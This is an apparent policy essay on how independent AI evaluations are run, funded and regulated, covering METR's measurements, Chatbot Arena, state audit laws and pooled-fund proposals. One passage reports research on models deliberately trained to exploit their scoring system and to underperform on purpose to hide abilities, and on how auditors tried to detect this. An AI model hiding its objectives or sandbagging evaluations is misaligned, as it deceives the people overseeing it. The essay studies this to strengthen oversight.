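A test can be good enough for one purpose and poor for another. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used benchmark scores to track the quality-adjusted price of AI services, and found that it fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Removing benchmarks that models might have seen in training barely altered the ranking of models (correlation 0.998), but it changed the yearly price trend by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the original figure. METR's acceleration estimate is also a rate of change, so a stable ranking of Anthropic's models would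 do little to show that the estimate is reliable.

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, has similar problems. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. In January METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, an 11-fold range. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had cut recent models' results by up to 20%, and that results were becoming more sensitive to modelling choices as models became too capable for the tasks. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable curves to the data and found that they matched past results equally well but gave very different forecasts.

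### The Chatbot Arena dispute

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, tests models on visitors' own requests instead of fixed questions. Each visitor sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. Developers advertise high positions on the leaderboard.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues argued that Chatbot Arena favoured large companies. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models before releasing Llama 4, and that developers could publish their best result and withhold the rest. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models had together received about 30%. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

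Testing many versions of a model raises the top score even if none is better than the others. When Singh's team submitted two identical copies of a model, the two scores differed by 17 points. If 27 equally good versions each had a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high.

The operators replied that their policy on private testing was public and open to every developer. They added that models keep collecting votes after release, which reduces the effect of a lucky early score, and that the paper's figure of a gain of up to 112% from access to Arena data came from a separate automated test. These replies answer the concern about luck well, but they are less convincing when a developer uses private tests to learn what voters like. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, which reached second place. The downloadable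 version later ranked 32nd.

The operators tightened their rules after the Llama episode and said they would change how the site selects models for comparison. Singh's team had enough data to show where the method gave an advantage, and the operators could change the method without either side having to prove bad faith.

### Deciding on the analysis in advance

Registering methods in advance could remove some of the evaluator's freedom to choose among them, as it did in drug trials. Before its next assessment of Anthropic, METR could publish the benchmarks and models it planned to include, the baseline period, the shape of the trend line and the result that would count as crossing the threshold. It could still run other analyses if it labelled them as later additions.

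AI researchers have made only limited use of registering their analysis plans in advance. Zhu registered the check on leaked benchmarks before running it, which makes the awkward result more believable, but that was an economics paper, not a safety assessment. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic. This makes it less likely that the team picked an analysis to get the answer it wanted, though a registered plan would have let readers check.

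A public plan would also limit the developer. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed the change, but another evaluator might not have.

Registration works only if the plan settles the point in dispute. The two sides in CLARITY-BPA shared their animals but didn't agree on what pattern of results would change their minds. France's AI evaluation institute now advises evaluators to start from the decision their work will inform and ask which results would change it, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). For Anthropic's threshold, that would mean deciding in August what should happen if the result were 1.97.

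### Second teams and blind tests

Giving the same evidence to a second team would show how much a conclusion depends on the first team's choices. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams of analysts the same football data and asked whether referees were more likely to send off players with darker skin. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, and 20 of the 29 teams found a statistically significant link. The teams had no stake in the answer, and differences in skill alone did not explain the spread.

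In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth team failed, and it was the only one that could query the model but not examine its internal workings or training data. A developer that offered only this kind of access could therefore receive a report that finds no flaw, even from a competent team.

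The exercise resembles a proficiency test, in which an examiner who knows the answer checks whether a laboratory can find it. American medical laboratories have to pass such tests, typically on five samples three times a year. But staff usually know which samples are tests and may take more care with them. The Houston Forensic Science Center therefore began adding disguised test samples to its normal work in 2015. By the end of 2018, its analysts had completed about 900 and recognised only about 50 as tests.

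An AI version could give evaluators several models, some of which researchers had secretly trained to hide a dangerous ability. The UK AI Security Institute tried this in 2025 with five models. Its testers could not reliably tell which ones were deliberately underperforming, and methods that relied only on the models' answers did badly. This is a reason for caution when an evaluation finds no dangerous ability. But the testers knew they were taking part in an exercise, and an artificial flaw may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. Disguising a test as an ordinary job would be difficult, because a developer would have to help and there are very few such jobs.

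Evaluation organizations can have their staff review one another's work. After one METR evaluator had been in job talks with Anthropic, METR had a colleague without a conflict review that evaluator's work. The evaluator later declined the offer. This kind of review guards against bias from a personal tie, but the two colleagues probably share most of METR's assumptions about method.

### Dissent and outside reviews of a method

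When evaluators cannot agree, they can publish the disagreement. METR already does this. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued in a July note that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, and opened by saying that others at METR disagreed. METR's acceleration report also acknowledged that its team was not unanimous, but a reader would learn more from each member's own estimate and main reason. Five estimates between 1.8 and 2.2 would show much closer agreement than five between 1.2 and 3, even if the average were the same.

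An evaluator's disagreement with the developer can be equally informative. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR accepted that the risk was very low but rejected much of the argument for it. Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but tests after the model's release had since supported the conclusion. A simple pass or fail would not have shown METR's objections or its reliance on the later tests.

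These practices cannot reveal a fault that every evaluator shares. Forensic science had that problem for decades, because examiners trained one another and courts accepted their methods out of habit. In 2009 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that no forensic method except DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person with a high degree of certainty. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reviewed several methods and found that fingerprint comparison was valid but more error-prone than many people assumed, and that bite-mark analysis did not meet scientific standards.

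The council asked for studies in which examiners judged samples whose true source the researchers knew, and it did not accept long experience or agreement among practitioners as a substitute. Prosecutors objected strongly, and the Justice Department declined to adopt the recommendations, so a review does not guarantee that anyone will stop using a weak method. A similar panel for AI could examine one claim at a time, such as the claim that a low score on a biology benchmark means a model cannot help a novice build a weapon. It should include measurement specialists who neither designed the benchmark nor work with its users.

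### What the international guidance covers

Government bodies have begun to write common advice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed a best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026, around the time of its meeting in Seoul, which industry and civil society attended. The network's members wrote the document, building on draft guidance from the American standards agency. They are public bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some of the members also test models, so they too are advising on work they do.

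Much of the advice addresses the faults described in Eriksson's review. Evaluators should define what they want to measure before they start, explain why the chosen tasks represent it, and check for leaked questions and for benchmarks that have become too easy. If a computer grades the answers, people should check a sample. Evaluators who adjust their prompts to draw out a model's full ability should record each change and its effect, so that an outsider could check whether the evaluators stopped as soon as they got a convenient result.

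The document covers only how to run existing automated tests. It leaves out how to build a test, how to interpret the result, and how to study whether AI helps people do harmful things. It also leaves most of the special problems of testing AI agents to other guidance, though the network plans to work on agents next. METR's acceleration estimate and the dispute over Anthropic's threshold mostly raise questions of interpretation, so an evaluator could follow every recommendation and still face both problems.

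### Methods that have to keep changing

AI may outgrow evaluators' methods within months, which is a serious objection to fixing those methods in advance. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR researchers warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. An evaluator bound to benchmarks from 2024 would now be using tests that nearly every leading model passes. The long wait for official tests of hormone-like chemicals shows how far a slow procedure can fall behind.

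Evaluators can fix the procedure for changing a method while leaving the method free to change. Statistical agencies do this with consumer prices. They replace goods in the basket on a set schedule, with a period in which they have prices for both the old and new baskets. An AI evaluator could announce a new set of benchmarks before seeing how the next model scores on it, run both sets on several existing models, and publish both results with the reasons for the change. If a ratio fell from 2.1 to 1.8 after the switch, readers would know how much of the fall came from the method.

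Some organisations already disclose changes to their methods. Epoch AI published its reasons when it moved its index to a different statistical model. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new model gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. METR disclosed its 20% correction, and Anthropic disclosed that it had used fewer evaluations for Opus 4.8. But all three decided for themselves when to change and what to report. Where a threshold depends on the result, someone other than the developer should approve a change in method, preferably before the new score is known.

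An overlap period also needs models that both sets of tests can measure. When the strongest models score close to 100% on the old set, evaluators have to link the two scales through weaker models and assume the link holds for the strongest ones. An urgent new danger may not leave time for an overlap. An evaluator should then use the new test immediately and say that it is untried, because waiting to validate it could mean missing the danger.

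## Laws and proposals for independent AI evaluation

Almost all outside evaluation of AI developers so far has been voluntary, and most developers could end it if they chose. A law can make evaluation compulsory, set the criteria or let someone other than the developer choose the evaluator. By December 2026, American states had passed laws that did some of this, but none clearly took the choice of evaluator away from the developer.

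### State laws

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 creates an official status for independent verification organisations (IVOs), bodies that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for designation, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The agency must consider whether applicants have the necessary technical skill, manage their conflicts of interest and stay free of control by the companies they assess. Developers do not have to hire an IVO. IVOs may charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result.

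Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The agency has to look at existing standards, but it doesn't have to write a test that an AI system must pass. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an earlier draft, from June, would have created a seven-member commission to write both minimum and advanced standards for AI systems.

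Lawmakers also reduced the legal protection developers would get from passing. One early draft gave the developer of a certified model a defence against lawsuits over injuries, and a later one let courts presume that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is only one piece of evidence in such a case. This gives developers less reason to hire an IVO, but also less reason to look for a lenient one.

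The companion law, AB 1405, covers audits that assess the controls a company needs to comply with state law. From 2029 only auditors on a public register may conduct them. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) includes several rules on independence:

- Auditors must refuse a case if a financial, business or job tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.
- They may not assess work that they did for the company themselves.
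- Nobody may seek or discuss a job with the company while working on its audit.
- Anyone who worked there in the past 12 months, with a material part in the subject of the audit, must stay off the case.

The METR evaluator who was negotiating with Anthropic was in the kind of job talks that AB 1405 bans, but the ban would probably not have applied because METR was studying the pace of AI research, not compliance with California law. The legislature dropped a proposed 12-month ban on joining the company after an audit, so an auditor could open job talks within days of finishing. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead of those in AB 1405. The auditor must tell the company what it could not examine, but AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish the report.

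Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because they would add a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing.

Connecticut passed a smaller scheme, HB 5222, in May. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, a November 2026 paper by Uma Kalkar and colleagues, describes it as a voluntary pilot in which the state can approve up to five IVOs. The IVOs will assess AI systems against the state's risk standards, and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful.

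Illinois is the only state to require outside audits of AI developers. From 2028, SB 315 will require a yearly audit of any developer with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The developer hires the auditor, who must have expertise in the safety of such models. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explains each failure. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the law covers. The penalty for each later violation can reach $3 million.

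The audit has a limited purpose. The law firm Akerman points out that auditors will check whether developers follow their own stated protocols. A developer must publish the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, but it chooses those thresholds. If it sets one so high that no planned model will reach it, an auditor could still find that the developer had followed its protocol. Good Laboratory Practice, the standard for chemical safety tests, had the same weakness.

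AI companies backed the Illinois bill, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026), and it passed the state House 110 to 0. Their support alone doesn't show that they captured it, because companies may prefer a rule they can tolerate to an unknown one later. The law lets Illinois accept compliance with federal rules at least substantially equivalent to its own, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains, so a federal audit could eventually replace the state's.

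### Europe and Washington

Developers that sign the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act agree to run their own tests and bring in qualified, independent evaluators. They appoint these evaluators themselves. They don't need outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

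The exception for companies that search for a qualified evaluator and find none makes the definition of "qualified" important. If the European AI Office is too strict about past ties to developers, few evaluators will qualify, and more companies will be able to use the exception. If it is too lenient, evaluators with close ties to developers will count as independent.

The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that in July 2026 the Office proposed scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Under the proposal, evaluators should be free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Experts from 19 organisations commented on it. The Office had chosen them partly for their experience in evaluating these models, so some will presumably be scored on criteria they helped to refine.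 The evaluators who wrote AEF-1 were in a similar position, but here a public body makes the final decision.

AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies may therefore choose their auditors a month before anyone settles the standards those auditors would presumably apply. Kalkar and colleagues fear that the Accord will undermine independent verification by leaving the companies in charge of it.

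Dashes in the table mark unknown terms.

| | Compulsory? | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Who writes the criteria | What counts as independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | No, but auditors of legal compliance must register from 2029 | The company | The company, at market rates | The state, for evaluators; IVOs propose their own tests | No control by the company and no fee tied to results; for registered auditors, also limits on job talks and recent employment |
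| Connecticut | No | The state approves up to five IVOs | – | The state | – |
| Illinois | Yes, yearly from 2028 | The developer | The developer | The law sets the topics; the developer writes its own safety framework | Financial independence from developers |
| EU code of practice | For signatories, with exceptions | The developer | – | The code, with a scoring system in preparation | Freedom from managerial, financial and operational influence |
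| White House Accord | No | The company | The company | Minimum standards due in January 2027 | – |

In Congress, a June discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would have developers hire federally licensed IVOs, according to DLA Piper (2026). It would also override some state laws and shield IVOs from lawsuits, including for carelessness, except in cases of wilful misconduct. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require checks by licensed IVOs every six months. By 4 December, according to the publication Transformer, there were three major proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Schiff's bill would require approval before an advanced model's release, and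 the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. None of these proposals has passed.

### When the developer pays its chosen evaluator

Under the arrangements in Illinois and California, the company picks its evaluator and pays it directly. Credit rating agencies worked this way before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies such as Moody's to rate the securities they had made by bundling mortgages, and a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could try another. In 2011 the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's had given its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

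Besides fees, another cause was that the agencies' models underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once. But a bank had no reason to complain about a mistake that gave its securities a better rating.

The rating agencies already had official recognition from the US government, much as IVOs will have from California, but this did not stop banks from shopping around for favorable ratings. Recognition may even have made inflated ratings more damaging, because regulations required some investors to hold highly rated securities. California has avoided part of this problem by giving audits little legal weight, but that could change if other laws or insurers start requiring a report from a designated IVO.

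In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign a rating agency to each new structured finance security. The final law instead required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea first, and the SEC never adopted it. Congress left banks free to choose their rating agencies even though the agencies had just contributed to a worldwide financial crisis. Supporters of assigned AI evaluators should expect at least as much resistance.

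### A compulsory pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers should pay for evaluation without controlling it. Their system would work roughly as follows:

1. A law makes developers pay a fee into a common fund in advance, on a sliding scale that also reflects how much work their models need.
2. A designation body decides which evaluators are qualified for which kinds of work.
3. Evaluators bid for a case by submitting a plan with the question, the methods and the evidence they would need.
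4. A committee chooses among the qualified bidders and compares prices only between plans that are good enough. Companies have no vote.
5. The developer can object to an evaluator's conflict of interest or lack of skill, but it cannot pick the replacement.
6. The fund pays as the evaluator completes agreed steps, whatever the findings.

The fund's administrator would not see the findings, so it could not reward a lenient evaluator with more work. It would also set aside money for repeat tests, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for finding more failures, which should discourage them from exaggerating small problems.

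The cost looks manageable. If six developers each had two evaluations a year at $2 million apiece, the total would be $24 million. Adding a quarter for repeat tests and administration brings it to $30 million, or $5 million per developer. That is 1% of the revenue at which Illinois starts to count a developer as large. These prices are invented, but even if the real ones were several times higher, the fee would still be small compared with the cost of building the models being evaluated.

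Kalkar and colleagues rely most on the precedent of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The board inspects the firms that audit public companies and can punish them for bad work. Public companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, and the SEC approves its budget.

However, the fee pays for the inspections, while public companies still choose and pay their own auditors. So the board is a good precedent for a compulsory fee and for re-checks, but not for assigning evaluators. In 2023 its inspectors found that in about 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. They deliberately review many risky audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, but the figure suggests that inspection alone doesn't make auditors careful.

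The board has also had trouble with staff leaving for the firms it inspects. In 2019 the audit firm KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty, partly for using secret lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Former board staff hired by KPMG had helped it get the lists. An AI oversight body would need limits on its own staff moving to the firms it inspects, as well as on evaluators moving to developers.

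### The clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists published a similar proposal by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh in September 2026. They want Congress to create a federal clearinghouse that would accredit and oversee private auditors and assign them to audits. Industry fees would pay for it, but developers could choose whether to take part.

Optional fees may be easier to get through Congress, and careful developers might join to show customers that their models are safe. But a developer that expects a bad report has the most reason to stay out, and one that gets a bad report can leave. If a few developers provided most of the money, the clearinghouse that assigns evaluators would have a reason to keep them happy, just as an evaluator does when it depends on repeat business. Congress could reduce this risk by making participation a condition of selling AI to the federal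 government, or by requiring developers to commit for several years.

Payment in advance helps keep a reviewer independent, but only while the money lasts. Meta runs a board that reviews its decisions to remove or keep posts, and it paid for the board through a trust with $130 million over six years. Meta cannot take that money back but, as Kalkar and colleagues observe, the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust.

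### Tax funding and philanthropy

A legislature can use taxes to fund a public agency that tests models itself or hires others to do it, so developers have no fee to withhold. In July 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, started a small programme of this kind. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), researchers can volunteer a model for tests on hidden data that nobody could have used in training. The first three tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme sets a precedent for neutral testing but does not yet check for the most dangerous abilities. NTIA has also argued that the federal government should give outside evaluators money and technical resources.

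A government can influence an agency it funds by cutting its budget or replacing its leaders. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made American agencies less independent of the president's party, so they prefer private auditors under public supervision. Limits on government pay may also make it hard for agencies to hire people whom AI developers want.

Philanthropists can fund evaluators without waiting for a law, and METR exists largely because they did. But donors can stop giving, and some of the largest have a stake in the companies being evaluated. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests that an independent manager should run any common fund and publish the qualifications assessors need. It cites the AI Safety Fund, which the nonprofit Meridian Institute originally ran. Such a manager can keep donors out of decisions about individual grants, but donors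 still decide whether to keep contributing to the fund.

Joint funding by a regulator and industry has worked in at least one bitter dispute. The Health Effects Institute studies air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry. One committee chooses the research, and a separate one reviews the results. Industry had attacked two studies that linked fine particles in the air with early death. In 2000 the institute published a reanalysis that largely confirmed their findings. The reanalysis was hard to dismiss as the work of either side, although this is a single case and the raw data already existed.

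### Dividing the three jobs

In Kalkar and colleagues' plan, one body writes the criteria, another decides who may evaluate, and a third does the evaluation. Evaluators report their findings, and regulators, courts or buyers decide what should happen. An evaluator could no longer write the standard for its own independence, judge whether it meets that standard, and then help decide how much risk is acceptable. An arbitrator would settle disputes about access, and a separate panel of evaluators would handle disputes about findings.

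The plan's weak point is the number of people it needs. It calls for at least six kinds of supporting body, including ones to certify individual evaluators and to check methods. Many of these bodies don't exist yet, and they could all need the same few experts.

A rough calculation shows when this becomes a problem. Suppose six developers each have two evaluations a year, and each evaluation takes five specialists three months. That is 180 person-months of work, enough for 15 people full-time. If the other bodies need 20 specialists, the system needs at least 35. With 60 qualified people, it would work comfortably even if a quarter of the evaluators had to stay away from any particular developer. With 30, only ten would be left to evaluate once the other bodies had their 20, and they could do two-thirds of the work.

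Nobody knows how many people are qualified to evaluate AI, and the number surely differs by subject. There are probably enough to check whether a company followed its published procedures, but perhaps not enough to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Lawmakers could fully separate the jobs of evaluating and rule-setting in the first case, and separate them less strictly in the second.

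Some of the 20 also don't need to be AI evaluators. Accreditors from medicine or engineering know how to check whether a laboratory is competent, statisticians can judge a method, and elected representatives should decide how much risk to accept. When a role requires a frontier specialist, the rule could apply case by case rather than to a whole career. Someone who designed a biology benchmark could then evaluate models with other tests while colleagues judged the benchmark.

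AB 1405 only partly achieves this. It bars auditors from assessing systems or controls they designed for the company under audit, but the ban would not cover a benchmark they designed for general use.

### How strong the evidence is for each feature

| Feature | Kind of evidence | Strength | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned evaluators | A randomised trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat; experiments on loyalty to whoever does the hiring | Strong as part of a package, untested alone | The clearinghouse and pooled-fund proposals |
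| Pooled pay | The same trial; reasoning about repeat business | Weak alone | The same proposals |
| Re-checks | The same trial; fraud cases in chemical testing | Strong for results that others can reproduce, weak for matters of judgement | The pooled-fund proposal |
| Cooling-off periods | Statistics on regulators' careers | Moderate evidence that future jobs matter, none on how long to wait | California, before an audit but not after |
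| Disclosure | Experiments with advisers and readers | Good evidence that it is not enough alone | California, where IVOs must report relevant changes in funding |
| Published dissent | Case histories from climate science; an experiment with 29 teams and one set of data | Good evidence that experts differ, little on whether publishing this improves decisions | Anthropic's proposed framework |

The state laws tend to use features with weaker evidence behind them, such as disclosure and short cooling-off periods, which cost little and take nothing away from developers. Assignment has better evidence behind it, but no state has clearly adopted it.

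Even the pooled-fund proposal differs from what researchers tested in Gujarat, where a lottery assigned the auditors. Kalkar and colleagues would allow a committee to choose among competing bids. Bidding makes sense when evaluators have different skills, but it gives them a reason to write the plan the committee wants. A lottery among the qualified bidders would be closer to the Gujarat design.

Illinois could start assigning auditors to developers without replacing its law. The law already lets a state agency charge large developers for the cost of running the scheme. The legislature could extend the fee to cover the audits and have the agency draw each developer's auditor from an approved list. A second auditor could then repeat a random sample of the first one's checks. This would work well for questions such as whether a developer had tested a model before release, because both auditors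 should reach the same answer from the records.

Anthropic has proposed stronger rules on dissent than any state has passed. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the company's June 2026 framework would have an evaluator read the developer's unredacted risk report and publish a review of it. The review would state whether the evaluator disagreed with any important claim and whether the redactions were appropriate. The framework requires only one evaluator and does not settle what happens when evaluators disagree with each other.

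### What the public says it wants

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of Americans surveyed favoured compulsory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if these slowed development. The result doesn't show which body people would trust to write the standards.

Fathom asked about this more directly in its 2025 research. It found that 56% of Americans said they would trust "independent subject matter experts" to develop safeguards for AI. After learning about IVOs, 67% had a positive impression of them, and 70% thought they were an important first step. But Fathom advocates IVOs and sponsored SB 813, so it had a reason to present the idea favorably, and most people would approve of independent experts in almost any field.

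A better test would describe the same organisation to all respondents but tell only half of them that some of its staff used to work for AI companies. The difference in trust would show how much support depends on the word "independent". Pollsters could also ask whether people would accept the organisation's verdict if it cleared a model they distrusted. Their answers would come closer to measuring legitimacy than approval of a general idea does.

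### Whose risks count

Kalkar and colleagues also object that the current approach to IVOs puts too much weight on catastrophes and on the companies that build models. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A risk of one death in each of 1,000 separate incidents would not meet this definition. Anthropic has suggested a similar threshold for when the government could act against a model.

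Most people meet AI in an ordinary product, such as a tutor in a classroom or software that screens job applications. The same model might be harmless when it drafts emails and unfair when it ranks candidates, and testing the model alone won't reveal this. The organisation using the product may also lack the information needed to evaluate it. When Michigan's state auditors examined the state's unemployment benefits software, the agency depended on an outside company for data and could not give them complete, timely records.

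There are good reasons to start with catastrophic risks. Catastrophes may be irreversible, whereas a court can compensate someone who unfairly lost a job. Only a few companies build the models most likely to cause a catastrophe. Experts are scarce, and spreading them across every use of AI could leave the worst dangers without a serious check. Kalkar and colleagues also have a stake in a broader approach, because two of them organise a programme that studies AI in everyday use. But many evaluations of everyday use need teachers, disability specialists or employment lawyers more than experts on biological weapons, so the two kinds of work would compete for money more than for people.

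The choice of risks also depends on who takes part in making the rules. The commission in the earlier version of SB 813 would have had two members from AI businesses, one member representing workers, and one from civil society. The final law replaced it with a state agency, which consults such groups "as appropriate". The agency must also set up working groups, whose only required members are engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts.
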